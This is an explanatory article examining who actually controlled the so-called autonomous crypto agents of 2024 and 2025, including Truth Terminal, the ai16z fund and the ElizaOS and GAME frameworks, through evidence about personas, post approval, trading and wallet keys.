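# Who ran the "autonomous" crypto agents of 2024 and 2025?

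## What were these agents, and what did "autonomous" claim?

Crypto agents are programs that use a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to write social media posts, handle cryptocurrency, or both. In late 2024 and early 2025, several of them gained large followings on X, and speculators traded tokens named after them, a few of which passed a billion dollars in valuation. Promoters called the agents autonomous, meaning roughly that they posted, invested and got rich by themselves. But people had built each agent, and outsiders mostly could not see how much they still did once the account was live.

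Strictly, an agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as posting messages or swapping tokens, from a list its developers supply. Its operator is the person or team that configures it, runs it and can stop it.

### How a model gets an account and a wallet

A language model takes in text and returns text. It has no X account and no money; ordinary software around the model supplies both.

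Suppose a developer, Mara, builds a bot named Pip. She writes a page describing Pip's character and a list of two permitted actions: post a message, or swap one token for another. Every half hour, her program collects the latest replies to Pip's account and sends them to a model with the character page and the list. The model returns a line of text, such as "post: good morning". Mara's program recognises the word "post" and passes the rest to X, along with an access code that X issued for the account. If the line reads "swap 20 dollars for FROG", the program drafts a payment instead. *Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the sector, describes the usual build in much the same way: a model at the core, with memory, planning and connections to outside tools around it.

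Mara can change this arrangement without anyone noticing, since Pip's followers will still see posts from Pip. She can hold Pip's drafts until she approves them, which engineers call having a human in the loop. She can tell the program to ignore any swap above $50. She can also log in to Pip's account and type a post herself.

The wallet works differently from the X account. Cryptocurrency consists of entries in a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. A wallet is an address on that ledger plus a private key, a secret number used to authorise, or "sign", payments from the address. No bank checks who is signing, so anyone with a copy of the key controls the funds, and the ledger looks the same whether Pip's program or Mara signed. The program can sign only if it has access to the key, which is normally stored on a machine Mara runs.

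A token is a tradable unit issued on a blockchain, and a launchpad is a platform where anyone admitted can issue one. Shen and colleagues classified 855 projects, 69 of them as launching or monetising agents. Many of the tokens around agents were memecoins, which *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) defines as coins tied to an internet meme, whose value depends largely on hype among small investors. A stranger could issue a PIP token without asking Mara. Traders would still count it as an agent token, but it would give its holders no claim on whatever is in Pip's wallet.

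Launchpads often price a new token with a bonding curve, a formula that ties the price to how many tokens people have bought. Say a launchpad creates a million PIP tokens and sets the price of the next one, in dollars, at the number already sold divided by a million. After 100,000 sales, the price is 10 cents, and buyers have paid an average of 5 cents per token, or about $5,000 in total. Market capitalisation is the current price multiplied by the number of tokens, so PIP's is $100,000. Holders could not get that much by all selling at once, because selling pushes the price back down the curve. Pip's own treasury, meaning the assets in its wallet, is separate and might be $300.

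### Truth Terminal

The Truth Terminal account set the pattern. Its maker, Andy Ayrey, is an artist and web designer who, according to The Information, lives in rural New Zealand. In early 2024 he set two copies of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Opus talking to each other indefinitely and published the transcripts on a site called Infinite Backrooms. In one of about 9,000 conversations, the models produced a mock religion based on "goatse", an obscene shock picture from the early web.

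Ayrey then tried to train a model on his own side of such chats, as a sort of clone of himself to keep Claude company. He told Pirate Wires, a technology publication, that he botched the code. The training data consisted mostly of messages that Claude had refused to go along with, and the resulting model was a crude, attention-seeking, adolescent version of Ayrey, fixated on the goatse religion. He had built it on Llama, a model that Meta lets anyone download. In mid-2024 he gave the model an X account.

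Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, was among its first few dozen followers. That July he negotiated with the account in public. International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding* lists the terms the bot posted: a processor of its own, $10,000 to $15,000 for "AI tunings" and $20,000 to $30,000 for "financial security". Andreessen agreed and sent $50,000 in bitcoin. The Daily Dot wrote that the money went "to the bot—or to Ayrey". Its reporter could not tell whether the agent used the wallet at all, and noted that whoever controlled it soon moved most of the bitcoin through a series of other wallets.

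In October 2024 the account began posting about a new species of goatse, "Goatseus Maximus". An anonymous user of the launchpad pump.fun issued a token of that name, with the ticker GOAT, and Truth Terminal endorsed it. *Existential Conversations* reports that GOAT's market capitalisation passed $500 million in little more than a week, and Pirate Wires puts its peak at $1.3 billion. Andreessen denied owning GOAT or having any connection to it.

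The bot that headlines called "the first AI millionaire" received most of its fortune as gifts, although the headlines suggested it had made the money by trading. In *Terminal Of Truths* (2024), the blockchain-analysis company Arkham counted 1.93 million GOAT that other users had sent to the bot's wallet by mid-October. These tokens were worth about $635,000, or about 0.2% of GOAT's market capitalisation at the time. Pirate Wires reports that promoters of other tokens sent samples to the wallet, hoping the visibility would push up the price.

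### The boom and the fall

Imitators appeared within weeks. ai16z, a fund whose promoters presented an AI character modelled on Andreessen as its investor, started on the launchpad Daos.fun in October 2024. Token issuance for agents began the same month on Virtuals Protocol, the home of Luna, a virtual pop performer. aixbt, an account that posts market commentary, followed in November. Prices across the sector peaked in January 2025 and then collapsed. Fartcoin, another token that strangers had created from Truth Terminal's posts, reached $2.4 billion in January, according to Pirate Wires.

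The survey by Shen and colleagues, in a version that runs to September 2026, followed a fixed group of 275 tokens for seventeen months from 6 April 2025. By the end, 195 still traded, and the combined value had fallen 36.4%, from $18.05 billion to $11.48 billion. This may well understate the talking bots' losses, because the count starts three months after the peak and includes large infrastructure networks, a category that held about three quarters of the sector's value in 2026.

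### Five questions inside one word

On 20 October 2024, Truth Terminal posted a sentence containing the word "grouops". Followers decided that only a person could have made the mistake, and the GOAT token fell nearly 60%, to 21 cents, before recovering part of the loss. The Defiant's *Human-like Typo By AI Millionaire Nukes Token* records Ayrey's reply. He said the model's spelling got worse the longer it read Twitter, because it began to imitate what it saw. This is plausible, since language models tend to continue text in the same style, so a typo is weak evidence that a person wrote the post. Ayrey added that the bot "writes all of its own tweets" and that he did not inject messaging into its prompts. Traders had panicked over who wrote the posts, but Ayrey also said that he controlled the bot's wallet.

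Writers had used "autonomous" to mean both things, and others besides. Arkham described a bot able "to freely tweet autonomously" and looked forward to software with "financial sovereignty", though the same article concedes that the bot relied on human intermediaries to create its wallet. Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin. Welcome to the future?* credited the bot with an "apparently independent choice" to endorse GOAT. Andreessen's own firm spoke of a "bitcoin-wielding LLM" when introducing a16z crypto's podcast episode *AI bots & memecoins*. Chaffer, Cotlage and Goldston (2025) went furthest, arguing in *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* that agents on X were reshaping culture in ways that "transcend human control". Two of the three give a crypto organisation, Gemach DAO, as their affiliation. Their evidence was public posts and livestreams, which cannot establish whether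 a person approved a post before it went out.

It helps to ask about the jobs one at a time:

1. Who designs the persona?
2. Who selects or filters the posts?
3. Who decides the trades?
4. Who holds the keys and signs?
5. Who maintains the system and can stop it?

For any of these jobs, the evidence may show that a person does it, that software does it, or neither. Failing to show that an agent is autonomous is different from showing that a person runs it, and the two are easy to confuse when a token's price is falling.

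Developers write an agent's **persona** or train it in. *Deterministic AI Agent Personality Expression through Standard Psychological Diagnostics* (2025) prints a prompt for a crypto-posting agent that prescribes dry humour, forbids clichés and suggests that an open personality might explore "risky, innovative assets like AI tokens". The prompt also includes the instruction "Let your unpredictability be a strength", so a reader who took that agent's erratic posts as a sign of a free mind would have been mistaken. Truth Terminal is a less clear case because Ayrey had not planned the personality he got, but he chose the training method and the material, and he chose to put the result online.

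Ayrey's statements are the best available evidence of how Truth Terminal's posts were made. In July 2024 he said that the tweets were the bot's own, but that he filtered its responses before posting "to check for isms and infohazards", roughly bigotry and ideas that do harm by spreading. He later told Agnew, in *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, that the bot works by having him select "branches", which are alternative continuations of a text, and steer down the ones that seem new. In 2025 he told Pirate Wires that there was "stuff that I don't let Truth Terminal tweet".

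Accounts differ on how the posts reached X. The AI developer Nous Research described operators of such bots copying the model's output and pasting it into X by hand, whereas Solana Compass' *Truth Terminal* reports that Ayrey gave the model tools to read and write posts. The two accounts may describe different periods, or drafting and publishing may have been separate steps. By Ayrey's own account, the model's posts went through a person before reaching the public.

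None of these statements gives a figure for how much he held back. An operator who blocks one draft in a hundred leaves the feed mostly as the model generated it, but one who picks the best of ten is closer to an author, even if the model wrote every word. The Information's report that the bot hyped GOAT without prompting from Ayrey fits either case, because he could have approved a post he hadn't prompted. The claim that the model alone produced the wording may be true, but it rests on Ayrey's word, and nobody outside the project could check it.

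Ayrey made a decision about the bot's trading in October 2024, when he announced that he would leave its holdings alone until a transparent process for governing them existed, according to ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder*. The first large sale he disclosed came on 21 January 2025. Citing Ayrey's post, ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN* (2025) reports that he and a finance committee had discussed how to handle the wallet without upsetting the market, and that they accepted an anonymous private offer for part of the Fartcoin. Some of the proceeds went into more GOAT. Jakobson's headline in The Defiant, *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI’s Future*, also identifies the founder as the seller.

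By his own account, Ayrey held Truth Terminal's keys until January 2025, when a foundation, which acts through human custodians, took over the wallets. Giving the software a key as well would not have changed much. Nous Research points out that when a creator and a program both hold the X login and the private key, an outsider cannot tell which of them acted. Nous had a rival bot, TEE_HEE, to promote, but the point follows from how keys work. A program generated TEE_HEE's passwords and key inside a sealed area of a processor, so that no person would have the account's credentials for the first seven days.

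**Maintenance and stopping.** TEE_HEE's makers acknowledged that they could still "pull the power plug" on the one machine that ran it, so software can have sole possession of its keys while someone else can still shut it down. Maintenance also includes less visible powers, such as paying for the server or swapping in a different model. Token promoters harassed Truth Terminal, and one account got it to tweet about a token by threatening to throw it into a bathtub with a microwave. Ayrey could change the character's behaviour when he chose, and he responded by building a filter that reduced its interactions with crypto users.

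Mara's bot shows how much these answers can differ. If she deletes the approval queue, whatever the model returns goes straight to X. Pip then posts independently, and Mara sees each post only when its followers do. But she still wrote the character page, and she can shut down the server at any time. She has also switched off the swap action and does the trading herself, with a key that she keeps. A promoter could truthfully call Pip autonomous, but someone who bought PIP because they thought the word covered the wallet would be wrong. In 2024, Truth Terminal was less autonomous than Pip would be, because Ayrey read its posts before they went out.

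## What does the software decide, and what do its developers decide?

Developers could build a bot like Pip using a framework, which is ready-made code for connecting a language model to social media accounts, wallets and other services. The two dominant frameworks were ElizaOS, from the team behind ai16z, and GAME, from Virtuals Protocol. How much either framework leaves to the model depends on which actions the developers let the model choose from, and on what happens between the model choosing an action and that action taking effect.

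### ElizaOS

ElizaOS is open source, so anyone can read, copy and change the code. *Eliza* (Gao, Walters and colleagues, 2025), the development team's own paper, describes every part of ElizaOS as a regular program "under the full control of its user". The user here is whoever runs the agent, not the people who chat with it.

*Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026), a study of crypto agents that invest, outlines three stages in how the program handles an incoming message, such as a reply to one of the agent's posts. First, components called Providers add current information (wallet balances, token prices and the conversation so far) to the prompt, the text that goes to the model. The model then picks from the available Actions, such as replying or swapping tokens. Finally, Evaluators review the exchange and update the agent's memory, which later prompts can draw on.

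Developers choose what the model sees by choosing its Providers. Gao and colleagues list three built-in ones. One supplies the time, another supplies facts from the conversation, and a third calculates a boredom score for the agent from recent messages, which may be why an agent seems to lose interest in someone.

Developers write the agent's personality in a character file, which contains its biography, style rules, topics and sample messages. At any one time, the model receives the whole style section but only ten random lines of the biography, five sample messages and one topic, according to a digest of the project's Discord chat that elizaOS (2025) published in June. If an agent talks about frogs in the morning and interest rates at noon, the program may have changed the subject by giving the model a different topic.

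In the early versions, a timer also set when the agent posted on X. In December 2024 a contributor, 0xPBIT (2024), noted that several people had raised the idea of making X posts an action instead of a "hard coded client loop". In such a loop, the program waits for a set time, prompts the model for a post and publishes the result. The model writes the post but doesn't decide when to post or whether to post at all. The example in elizaOS's *Basic Bot Setup* posts every two to four hours and includes four sample posts for the model to imitate, such as "Building something new today!"

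The core ElizaOS program cannot trade on a blockchain, so an operator who wants an agent to trade has to add a plugin. Yu and colleagues counted more than 90 plugins in the project's registry and note that some ElizaOS agents cannot make transactions at all. Trading was also developed later than posting. According to ai16z's *X Space 10-25-24* (2024), a set of notes on a public audio session, the bot already tweeted and replied without human input "except to fix the occasional issues" while the developers were still working on token swaps.

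Gao and colleagues print a partial sketch of the plugin for Solana, a blockchain popular with memecoin traders. The plugin gives the model six possible actions, including a swap and a transfer. Ordinary code calculates how much to buy at each of four levels of conviction (none, low, medium and high). The model can choose a swap, but the code then looks up a trust score and cancels the swap if the score is below a minimum.

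The model doesn't handle the private key either. *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (2025), a security paper, reports that *Eliza*'s design keeps wallet keys and social media credentials away from the model. This is sensible because people can often trick a model into repeating text it has been given.

Gao and colleagues call their agents autonomous, but they reserve planning "without human intervention" for the most advanced of three stages of development and place Eliza somewhere between the basic and intermediate stages. Both framework teams later told Yu and colleagues that autonomous trading was rare among the agents they knew of.

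### Approval, dry runs and timers

From version 0.1.8, ElizaOS could hold posts for a person to approve. The release notes give only a title for the feature, "Add approval mechanism for Twitter posts via Discord bot", which implies that a team could review drafts in its own Discord channel. The version was in use by 22 January 2025, when elizaOS (2025) recorded a user's complaint about it, so the feature appeared around the time the market peaked.

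Agents that went live in October or November 2024 therefore started without it. Someone may still have been checking their posts, because a competent programmer could have added a similar step in an afternoon. Gao and colleagues also tick "Human-in-the-Loop" for Eliza in a table comparing frameworks, but they don't explain what the tick refers to.

A separate setting, the dry run, lets an operator see what the agent would post without publishing it. Developers were using it by December 2024. In January 2025, elizaOS (2025) logged a report that the setting stopped new posts but not replies. Version 0.1.8 includes a fix to the dry run, probably for this bug. Until then, a bot could have been publishing replies that nobody had read while its operator thought it was silent.

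Operators could also set how often the agent posted. The notes from October 2024 already mention new posts every few hours. An FAQ for the older versions, hosted on HackMD, suggests a setting of 900 to 1,200 seconds, or 15 to 20 minutes. The later X plugin counts in minutes, so anyone who copied those numbers would have got a bot that posted every 15 to 20 hours.

The defaults changed in later versions. With version 0.25.8, in February 2025, even the connection to X became a plugin that the operator had to add (elizaOS, 2025). According to elizaOS's documentation, the later plugin has a default interval of 90 to 180 minutes, keeps the dry run and leaves automatic posting off until the operator turns it on. The documentation lists no setting for approval by a person.

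### GAME

GAME gives the model more say over what to do next. It divides the work between a high-level planner, which sets tasks, and workers, which carry them out. The process runs roughly as follows:

1. The developer writes a goal for the agent and a description of its personality and its world.
2. The high-level planner reads these, along with the agent's current situation, and comes up with a task that would serve the goal.
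3. The planner picks a worker for the task, using descriptions that the developer wrote for each worker.
4. The worker, which is a planner on a smaller scale, picks one or more functions and fills in the details, such as which token to buy.
5. The developer's code for the function runs.

Virtuals Protocol's *virtuals python*, the instructions for one version of the software, makes clear that developers' descriptions are meant to influence the software's choices. If a developer describes a trading worker as "use this whenever people mention FROG", the software is likely to trade FROG often.

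Virtuals Protocol's *GAME* demonstrates the system with ten agents living in a Wild West town on the gaming platform Roblox, each with "their own unique personalities, desires and goals". One of them is Ignacio Morales, a raider whose goal is to cause as much chaos as possible and rob the rich. His developers wrote that goal into his character card, together with a backstory about betrayal. The planner combined the card with the state of the game, his previous actions and his memory to produce his next task. So the software made choices that nobody had written down in advance, but in pursuit of goals its developers had given it.

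The functions give developers even more room. According to Virtuals Protocol's *game node*, a function "can be any executable", meaning any piece of code. A function called "buy token" could buy the token at once. It could also message the developer and wait for a click before buying, or pass the order to a person who makes the trade by hand. In each case, the planner would get back a report that the purchase had gone through.

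Some creators never had to write functions. Project 37's *G.A.M.E Framework*, which reproduces the documentation, describes a ready-made X agent that a creator could switch on through the Virtuals website. Virtuals also helps run these agents. It hosts the GAME service, and the sample code on the software-security site Socket requires an access code for it, so the company could presumably cut an agent off.

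Yu and colleagues report that the Virtuals platform gives each agent an NFT, a one-of-a-kind token that serves as its identity and wallet address. Under the technical standard behind this, ERC-6551, whoever owns the NFT controls the wallet. To find out who controls the money, one would have to ask who holds that NFT and the key to the account it sits in.

### A post and a swap, step by step

Suppose Mara rebuilds Pip on ElizaOS version 0.1.8 and adds the Solana plugin. She lists four topics in the character file, sets Pip to post every 90 to 180 minutes, and has each draft sent to her for approval. Pip's wallet holds $300. Mara prompts the model to label each swap it proposes as low, medium or high conviction, which the plugin's formula currently converts into $5, $15 and $40. She sets the minimum trust score at 0.6.

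At 10:40 the timer runs out. The program selects "frogs" from the list of topics and sends the model a prompt for a post that includes the topic, the time, the wallet balance and FROG's 30% rise today. The model returns "the pond is waking up. FROG was never asleep." Mara sees this on Discord and approves it, and the program publishes it.

A follower replies, "so buy some, coward". The program sends the reply to the model with the latest prices and a list of actions: answer, ignore or swap. The model returns a swap into FROG with medium conviction. The code converts "medium" into $15 and looks up FROG's trust score. The score is 0.7, which is above the minimum, so the program signs the transaction with Pip's key. An Evaluator then prompts the model to pick out what is worth remembering and saves "Pip bought FROG" to memory.

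| Step | What the model chose | What Mara had fixed | Where a person could step in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time of the post | Nothing | The range of 90 to 180 minutes | Turn posting off, or post early |
| Topic and data | Nothing | The four topics and the Providers | Change the topics or the data |
| Wording | The text | Style rules, sample posts and the model itself | Reject the draft, or log in and type another |
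| Decision to swap | To swap, which token, and "medium" | The list of actions | Send Pip a message asking for a swap |
| Size and safety check | Nothing | The formula and the 0.6 minimum | Change either number, or block the swap |
| Signing | Nothing | The code that signs and where it finds the key | Use the same key to make another payment |
| Memory | Which fact to save | What the Evaluator looks for | Edit or delete the saved fact |

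The model made a real choice here, since it could have answered the follower with a joke and Mara did not know that it would buy FROG. But if she had set the minimum trust score at 0.8, the same output would have led to no trade, and outsiders would have seen no sign that Pip had tried. Judging by its title, the approval feature covers posts on X. To approve swaps too, Mara would have to add that step herself.

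If Mara had wanted Pip to buy FROG all along, she could also have arranged it without changing the post or the trade. She could have made frogs the only topic, removed every other token from the price data and sent the "coward" reply from a second account. The model would still have written the post and chosen the swap, so she could have said accurately that she had not told it what to buy.

On GAME, Mara would give Pip a goal, such as "entertain people and grow the treasury", and create one worker for posting and another for trading. The planner could then decide to buy FROG first and post about it later, or to skip the post. This gives the model more to decide than the timer does on ElizaOS. But Mara would still write the function that buys tokens, and she could put the same $40 ceiling in it.

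### Scripting, filtering and operating

Mara takes part in running Pip by scripting, filtering and operating. Scripting means fixing something beforehand, as she does with the topics and the buying formula. Filtering means checking the model's output before it takes effect. A person can do this, as Mara does on Discord, or code can do it, as with the trust score. Operating means doing the job by hand, for instance by typing a post or making a trade.

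All of these agents involve scripting, so a leaked character file would prove little. It would show that someone designed the agent's personality, but not who wrote its posts. Evidence that Andy Ayrey selected among Truth Terminal's drafts likewise doesn't show that he wrote the posts himself.

A scripted program can also run for weeks while nobody watches. Gao and colleagues say that almost all common blockchain tasks, such as transferring tokens and tracking prices, "can be automated through rule-based systems", which need no language model. A program that buys $10 of FROG every Monday runs by itself in the same sense as a washing machine does. Promoters who called an agent autonomous tended to suggest that it was also working out what to do. Running unattended is different from deciding a lot, which an agent can do even when someone checks each decision.

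In some cases, a person and the model each decide part of a post. The later X plugin lets a person ask the agent for a post in conversation, and the documentation gives the example "Can you tweet about the importance of open source?" The person chooses the subject and when to post, and the model writes the text. Followers would see an ordinary post from the agent.

### Why public code does not settle it

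ElizaOS is open source, so anyone can read the framework's code, but Yu and colleagues note that outsiders cannot inspect which plugins a particular agent uses. The blockchain doesn't show how an agent works either, because a payment looks the same there whoever signed it.

Much of the relevant information is in a private settings file, where an operator turns posting on, sets the intervals and enables the dry run. The project's documentation advises developers to keep this file out of any public copy of their code because it also contains passwords, so its absence is no sign that an operator has something to hide. The settings can also determine which parts of the program run. In sample code from elizaOS, the X plugin loads only if the file contains the necessary credentials. Someone reading that code would see the plugin but could not tell whether the live agent used it.

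Operators can also change the framework itself, since the licence allows it and they control the program. If an operator added a step that sent every trade to a person for approval, it would not appear in the public version. The platform an agent launched on does not identify its software either. A developer can use ElizaOS for an agent launched on Virtuals, and in the June 2025 digest an ElizaOS supporter says that many agents there use it. He was arguing that ElizaOS was the better framework, so he is not a neutral source.

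Version 0.1.8 added some support for recording what an agent does inside a trusted execution environment, the kind of sealed area that held TEE_HEE's key. These records could give outsiders better evidence. Without such evidence, outsiders can learn from the framework's name only what an agent might be able to do. One operator might switch on posting and trading in ElizaOS and leave it unattended for a week, while another runs the same version in dry-run mode, reads the drafts and pastes the best one into X.

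## Who ran the ai16z fund?

The team behind ElizaOS first attracted attention with an investment fund called ai16z. Shaw Walters, a San Francisco programmer known online as Shaw, launched it with several collaborators on 24 October 2024. The name plays on a16z, the usual abbreviation for Andreessen Horowitz, and the fund's supposed manager was a bot modelled on the firm's co-founder and called Marc AIndreessen, or AI Marc. Protos' *Marc Andreessen’s crypto-trading AI breakthrough is human-operated* quotes the fund's page, which described it as an "AI VC fund, fully managed by Marc AIndreessen".

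At the time, AI Marc could not trade. The project's notes imply that people were making the trades for it, and nobody seems to have published evidence that the language model ever chose an investment for the fund. Software may well have written and published most of AI Marc's posts, though.

### The launch on Daos.fun

ai16z called itself a DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation. The term is older than these agents and has nothing to do with AI. It means a group whose members hold tokens and are supposed to vote on what happens to a shared pot of money. Walters raised the pot on Daos.fun, a launchpad for such funds whose makers had human managers in mind.

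blocmates' *A beginner’s guide to daos.fun* explains the arrangement. Anyone who got through the platform's vetting could open a fund and spend a week collecting SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain, with every contributor paying the same price per token. The creator then took control of the money and invested it, while the fund's token traded separately at whatever price people would pay. When the fund expired, the platform would freeze its wallet and the token holders would share the contents. For ai16z, that date was 24 October 2025.

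Under these rules, the creator controlled the money, and a creator who wanted a bot to make the decisions would have had to build it. Yet the same guide described close to $1 million as "being autonomously traded by a random AI agent".

The real Andreessen gave the fund publicity when he posted a screenshot of AI Marc's X profile, which challenged him to an investing contest, with the words "GAUNTLET THROWN". The Block's *Marc Andreessen shoutouts help AI-powered VC fund ai16z to nearly $100 million* (2024) reported on 27 October that ai16z's market capitalisation had reached $96.6 million and then dropped to about $50 million. The fund itself held around $1 million of assets, mainly degenai, the token of Degen Spartan AI, another Walters bot.

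Whether a human or an AI managed the fund, it had at most $1 million to trade with. The $96.6 million reflected only what buyers were paying for ai16z tokens, and most of what they paid went to other traders. Someone who spent $1,000 on ai16z at the peak got a claim on about $10 of assets. For them to earn the money back from the fund alone, the fund would have had to grow almost 97-fold within a year. The $1 million would also have shrunk if the fund had tried to sell its degenai.

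### What the project promised in October

*Introducing ai16z* (elizaOS, 2024) reproduces the fund's launch statement, which is signed "Marc AIndreessen, Founding AI". The statement promised that the fund would run with "a high degree of autonomy" in its early stages and called the path to a fully autonomous economy "an incremental one".

The team was more specific the next day. In its notes on an audio session of 25 October, ai16z wrote that AI Marc would hold a large batch of degenai and "eventually trade with" it. He would be able to trade by himself "in the near future", and the team would then minimise human intervention. The team also wrote that he should be able to act on the blockchain himself, "not just have humans execute actions on his behalf". These notes are the best evidence about the fund's first days, because the people who built the bot wrote them, and what they wrote undercuts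 their own sales pitch.

In its recap of the first week, ai16z (2024) described three planned phases of trading, "Testing > Virtual > Live", starting with basic trades. As of 27 October, the bot was running on test servers, and the team hoped to move it later into a trusted execution environment. On 1 November, elizaOS (2024) still listed trading by the AI as a milestone on the roadmap.

The Block published both versions in the same article. Its reporter wrote that the bot was "in charge of" the fund, then quoted the project's FAQ about autonomous trading in the near future.

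### The Protos report

Protos, a crypto news site, rejected the claim. Its article probably appeared around 28 October 2024, since it describes the fall from the peak as having happened "since yesterday". The reporter wrote that people were trading memecoins with users' money on Daos.fun, that no AI operated any fund there, and that "the creator and owner of ai16z is a non-AI human named Shaw". The article calls this AI-washing, by analogy with greenwashing by polluting companies.

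The article's evidence is mostly about how the platform worked. Protos points out that Daos.fun was careful never to claim that AI agents owned or controlled any funds. It also quotes the descriptions of other funds, including one that "may or may not use AI to help make calculated bets". But it names no trade that Walters made and cites no wallet records, so it doesn't show a person at work in the way its headline suggests. Its conclusion about ai16z still holds up, because the project's notes from three days earlier support it.

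Protos writes that the fund's "assets" peaked at around $96 million and fell to $37 million, but those figures were market capitalisations. The treasury held about a hundredth of the higher figure. The drop meant that traders were paying less for the token, but a reader of the article might think that Walters controlled tens of millions of dollars and lost most of it in a day.

"Owner" is also too strong, because token holders had the claim on the fund's assets. The largest known holder was an investor called Elijah. In a statement that ai16z included in its recap, he says that he put in 80 SOL at the launch and ended up with 17% of the tokens. He sent some to Walters, who he says hadn't had a chance to buy any. Walters ran the fund, but by Elijah's account he started with no stake in it.

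### The marketplace of trust

AI Marc was supposed to pick investments with help from token holders, through a system the team called a marketplace of trust. Members with enough tokens could talk to it and recommend things to buy. It would track how much money it would have made by following each member's tips, then give more weight to members with good records. The size of a member's token holding would also count.

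According to elizaOS's *Marc AIndreeson*, a page on the bot's design, the system would calculate trust scores from simulated trades and show the scores on a public leaderboard without revealing anyone's wallet. At first, the bot would not hold or trade real tokens.

Suppose the program multiplied a member's trust score by the number of tokens they held. Ana has a score of 80 out of 100 and owns 100,000 tokens, while Ben has a score of 40 and owns a million. Ben's tips would then carry five times as much weight as Ana's, although his score is half of hers. The launch statement presented the link to holdings as protection against manipulation, presumably because it stops someone from gaining influence by opening a hundred accounts with one token each. But it also lets a member with many tokens keep their influence despite a poor record.

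Ben could also buy a token called FROG, recommend it, and wait for other members to buy it too. Their purchases would raise the price, the simulated trade would show a profit, and his trust score would go up. The designers listed gaming and collusion among the risks and proposed moderation, audits and automatic checks for odd patterns.

Even if it had worked perfectly, the system would have relied heavily on people. Members would have suggested the investments, and developers would have written the scoring formula. The model would have picked recommendations out of the chat, and the agent would have made the trades. "Fully managed by Marc AIndreessen" would still have been an odd description, though this could be a sensible way to invest and might beat one person's hunches.

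The marketplace took months to launch. In December 2024, Lightspeed's *Back to school*, a newsletter on the Solana industry, said AI Marc would create it once the platform was public. According to a digest by elizaOS, the marketplace was live by 12 February 2025 and producing signals (suggestions to buy or sell) from Telegram chats. The digest doesn't mention any purchases by AI Marc based on those signals.

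### Did AI Marc ever trade?

On 16 November 2024, before AI Marc had started trading, Blockhead's *AI Agents Enter Crypto Markets* (2024) reported that the bot was making investment choices and referred to its "autonomous activities on-chain". The article gives no example of a trade. Three days later, Nelson (2024) wrote more carefully in CoinDesk that ai16z "bills itself" as a fund that an AI agent completely manages. In December, Lightspeed was more careful still, reporting that the bot was "set to" trade the assets.

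The token reached its highest valuation, $2.6 billion, on 2 January 2025, according to *ElizaOS Founder Declares Token "Dead" Due to Lawsuit Settlement* (Castro, 2026). The next day, someone in the project's Discord chat asked when pmairca, AI Marc's name on X, would start trading. A member called shakejr answered that there was "no timeframe", according to elizaOS. He added that profits would be easy to track because "we have his wallet", presumably meaning the wallet's public address.

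The same member also told another user that day that ai16z's two agents "trade their portfolio", so one of his answers must have been wrong or loosely worded. The first answer fits better with the rest of the day's conversation. Jin, one of the project's organisers, told partners that the big promotional push would wait until the autonomous traders were working. A partner asked when pmairca would trade around the clock and got no reply.

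These exchanges come from summaries that a program probably wrote, since jin was developing one to condense the Discord chats. The summaries differ on some details, so no single phrase in them is strong evidence. But the lack of a start date matches the October plans and the wording of the December newsletter. On this evidence, buyers valued the token at $2.6 billion before its AI manager had begun managing the fund.

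Around the time the project changed its name in late January, its website had both versions on one page. elizaOS's *Autonomous Investing by AI Agents* stated in the present tense that agents were using the DAO's assets "to execute precise trade strategies". In the FAQ below, the team wrote that it was still working on the "autonomous investor".

Gifts are a likelier source of most of the fund's growth than AI Marc's trading. elizaOS's *January 20-26, 2025* (2025) records the team's report that assets under management had gone from $75,000 to $25 million in three months. AI Marc can't have earned most of that if it hadn't started trading by 3 January. The DAO received degenai at the start, and the makers of an unofficial pmairca coin sent it 4.2% of the coin's supply. Other projects donated tokens as "tributes", and on 14 January elizaOS noted Walters's proposal that partner projects give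 10% of theirs.

The page on AI Marc's design does describe some real trades, under the heading "Liquidation Phase". If less than $500,000 of a token changed hands in a day, the program sold at most $500 of it at a time and waited at least five hours between sales. Selling a $20,000 holding would take at least 40 sales, or just over eight days. For tokens with more trading, the program waited for someone to buy and then sold 20% to 40% of the amount purchased. Both rules would limit how far the sales pushed the price down. The team put 70% of the "profits" into ai16z and had bought more than 200,000 tokens by the time the page was written.

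The page is undated, but it links to Andreessen Horowitz's list of big ideas for 2025, so it dates from late 2024 at the earliest. At the price on 26 January 2025, 200,000 tokens would have cost about $150,000, though the actual cost could be quite different if the purchases were made at another time.

These sales may have run unattended. But they followed fixed rules about volume, timing and size, with some random numbers, and software can follow such rules without a language model. The page doesn't mention the model choosing which tokens to sell. So there is some evidence that software traded for the fund, but none that AI Marc's investment judgement was involved.

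Degen Spartan AI, a separate agent from the same team, did more trading than AI Marc. In January 2025 its developers called autonomous trading their top priority, and on 12 February the team announced that a new version had bought a memecoin called POPCAT. That purchase isn't evidence for or against AI Marc. Outsiders would also have had trouble verifying much about Degen Spartan AI. The weekly record for late January describes members discussing how to spread its trades over several wallets so that nobody could copy them, which would also have hidden the trades from anyone checking.

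### Who controlled the treasury?

An argument in January 2025 gives the clearest view of people making the fund's decisions. On 25 January, the team was planning to put donated tokens into liquidity pools, which hold paired tokens for traders to swap against. elizaOS's *Fact Briefing* (2025) explains that this would avoid selling the treasury's assets directly, but by 29 January the treasury was selling them.

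Walters told angry partners that it was an emergency. According to elizaOS's summary of his explanation, a $3 million position in a liquidity pool was threatening the price of ai16z, and the treasury had sold small amounts of partners' tokens to counter it. He also said the money would help pay for development, which cost $3 million a year according to one channel's summary and $4 million according to another's. He had filtered the holdings by size, value and whether the project was known. He cancelled the plan after the partners objected.

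Walters gave the reasons for selling, set the criteria, and called the plan off when people complained. That account does not mention AI Marc. A person decided that the fund should sell, though a program may have carried out the individual sales. The liquidation rules described above would have suited the job, but no document connects them to the sales.

Token holders weren't in charge either, at least not formally. During the dispute, the team was still discussing how to introduce voting through a service called Realms, which required members to deposit tokens before voting, a requirement many partners disliked. The project had been telling buyers since October that Walters could not create new ai16z tokens without a vote of the DAO. That may well have been true, but the rule limited the token's supply and did not stop anyone from selling what the treasury owned.

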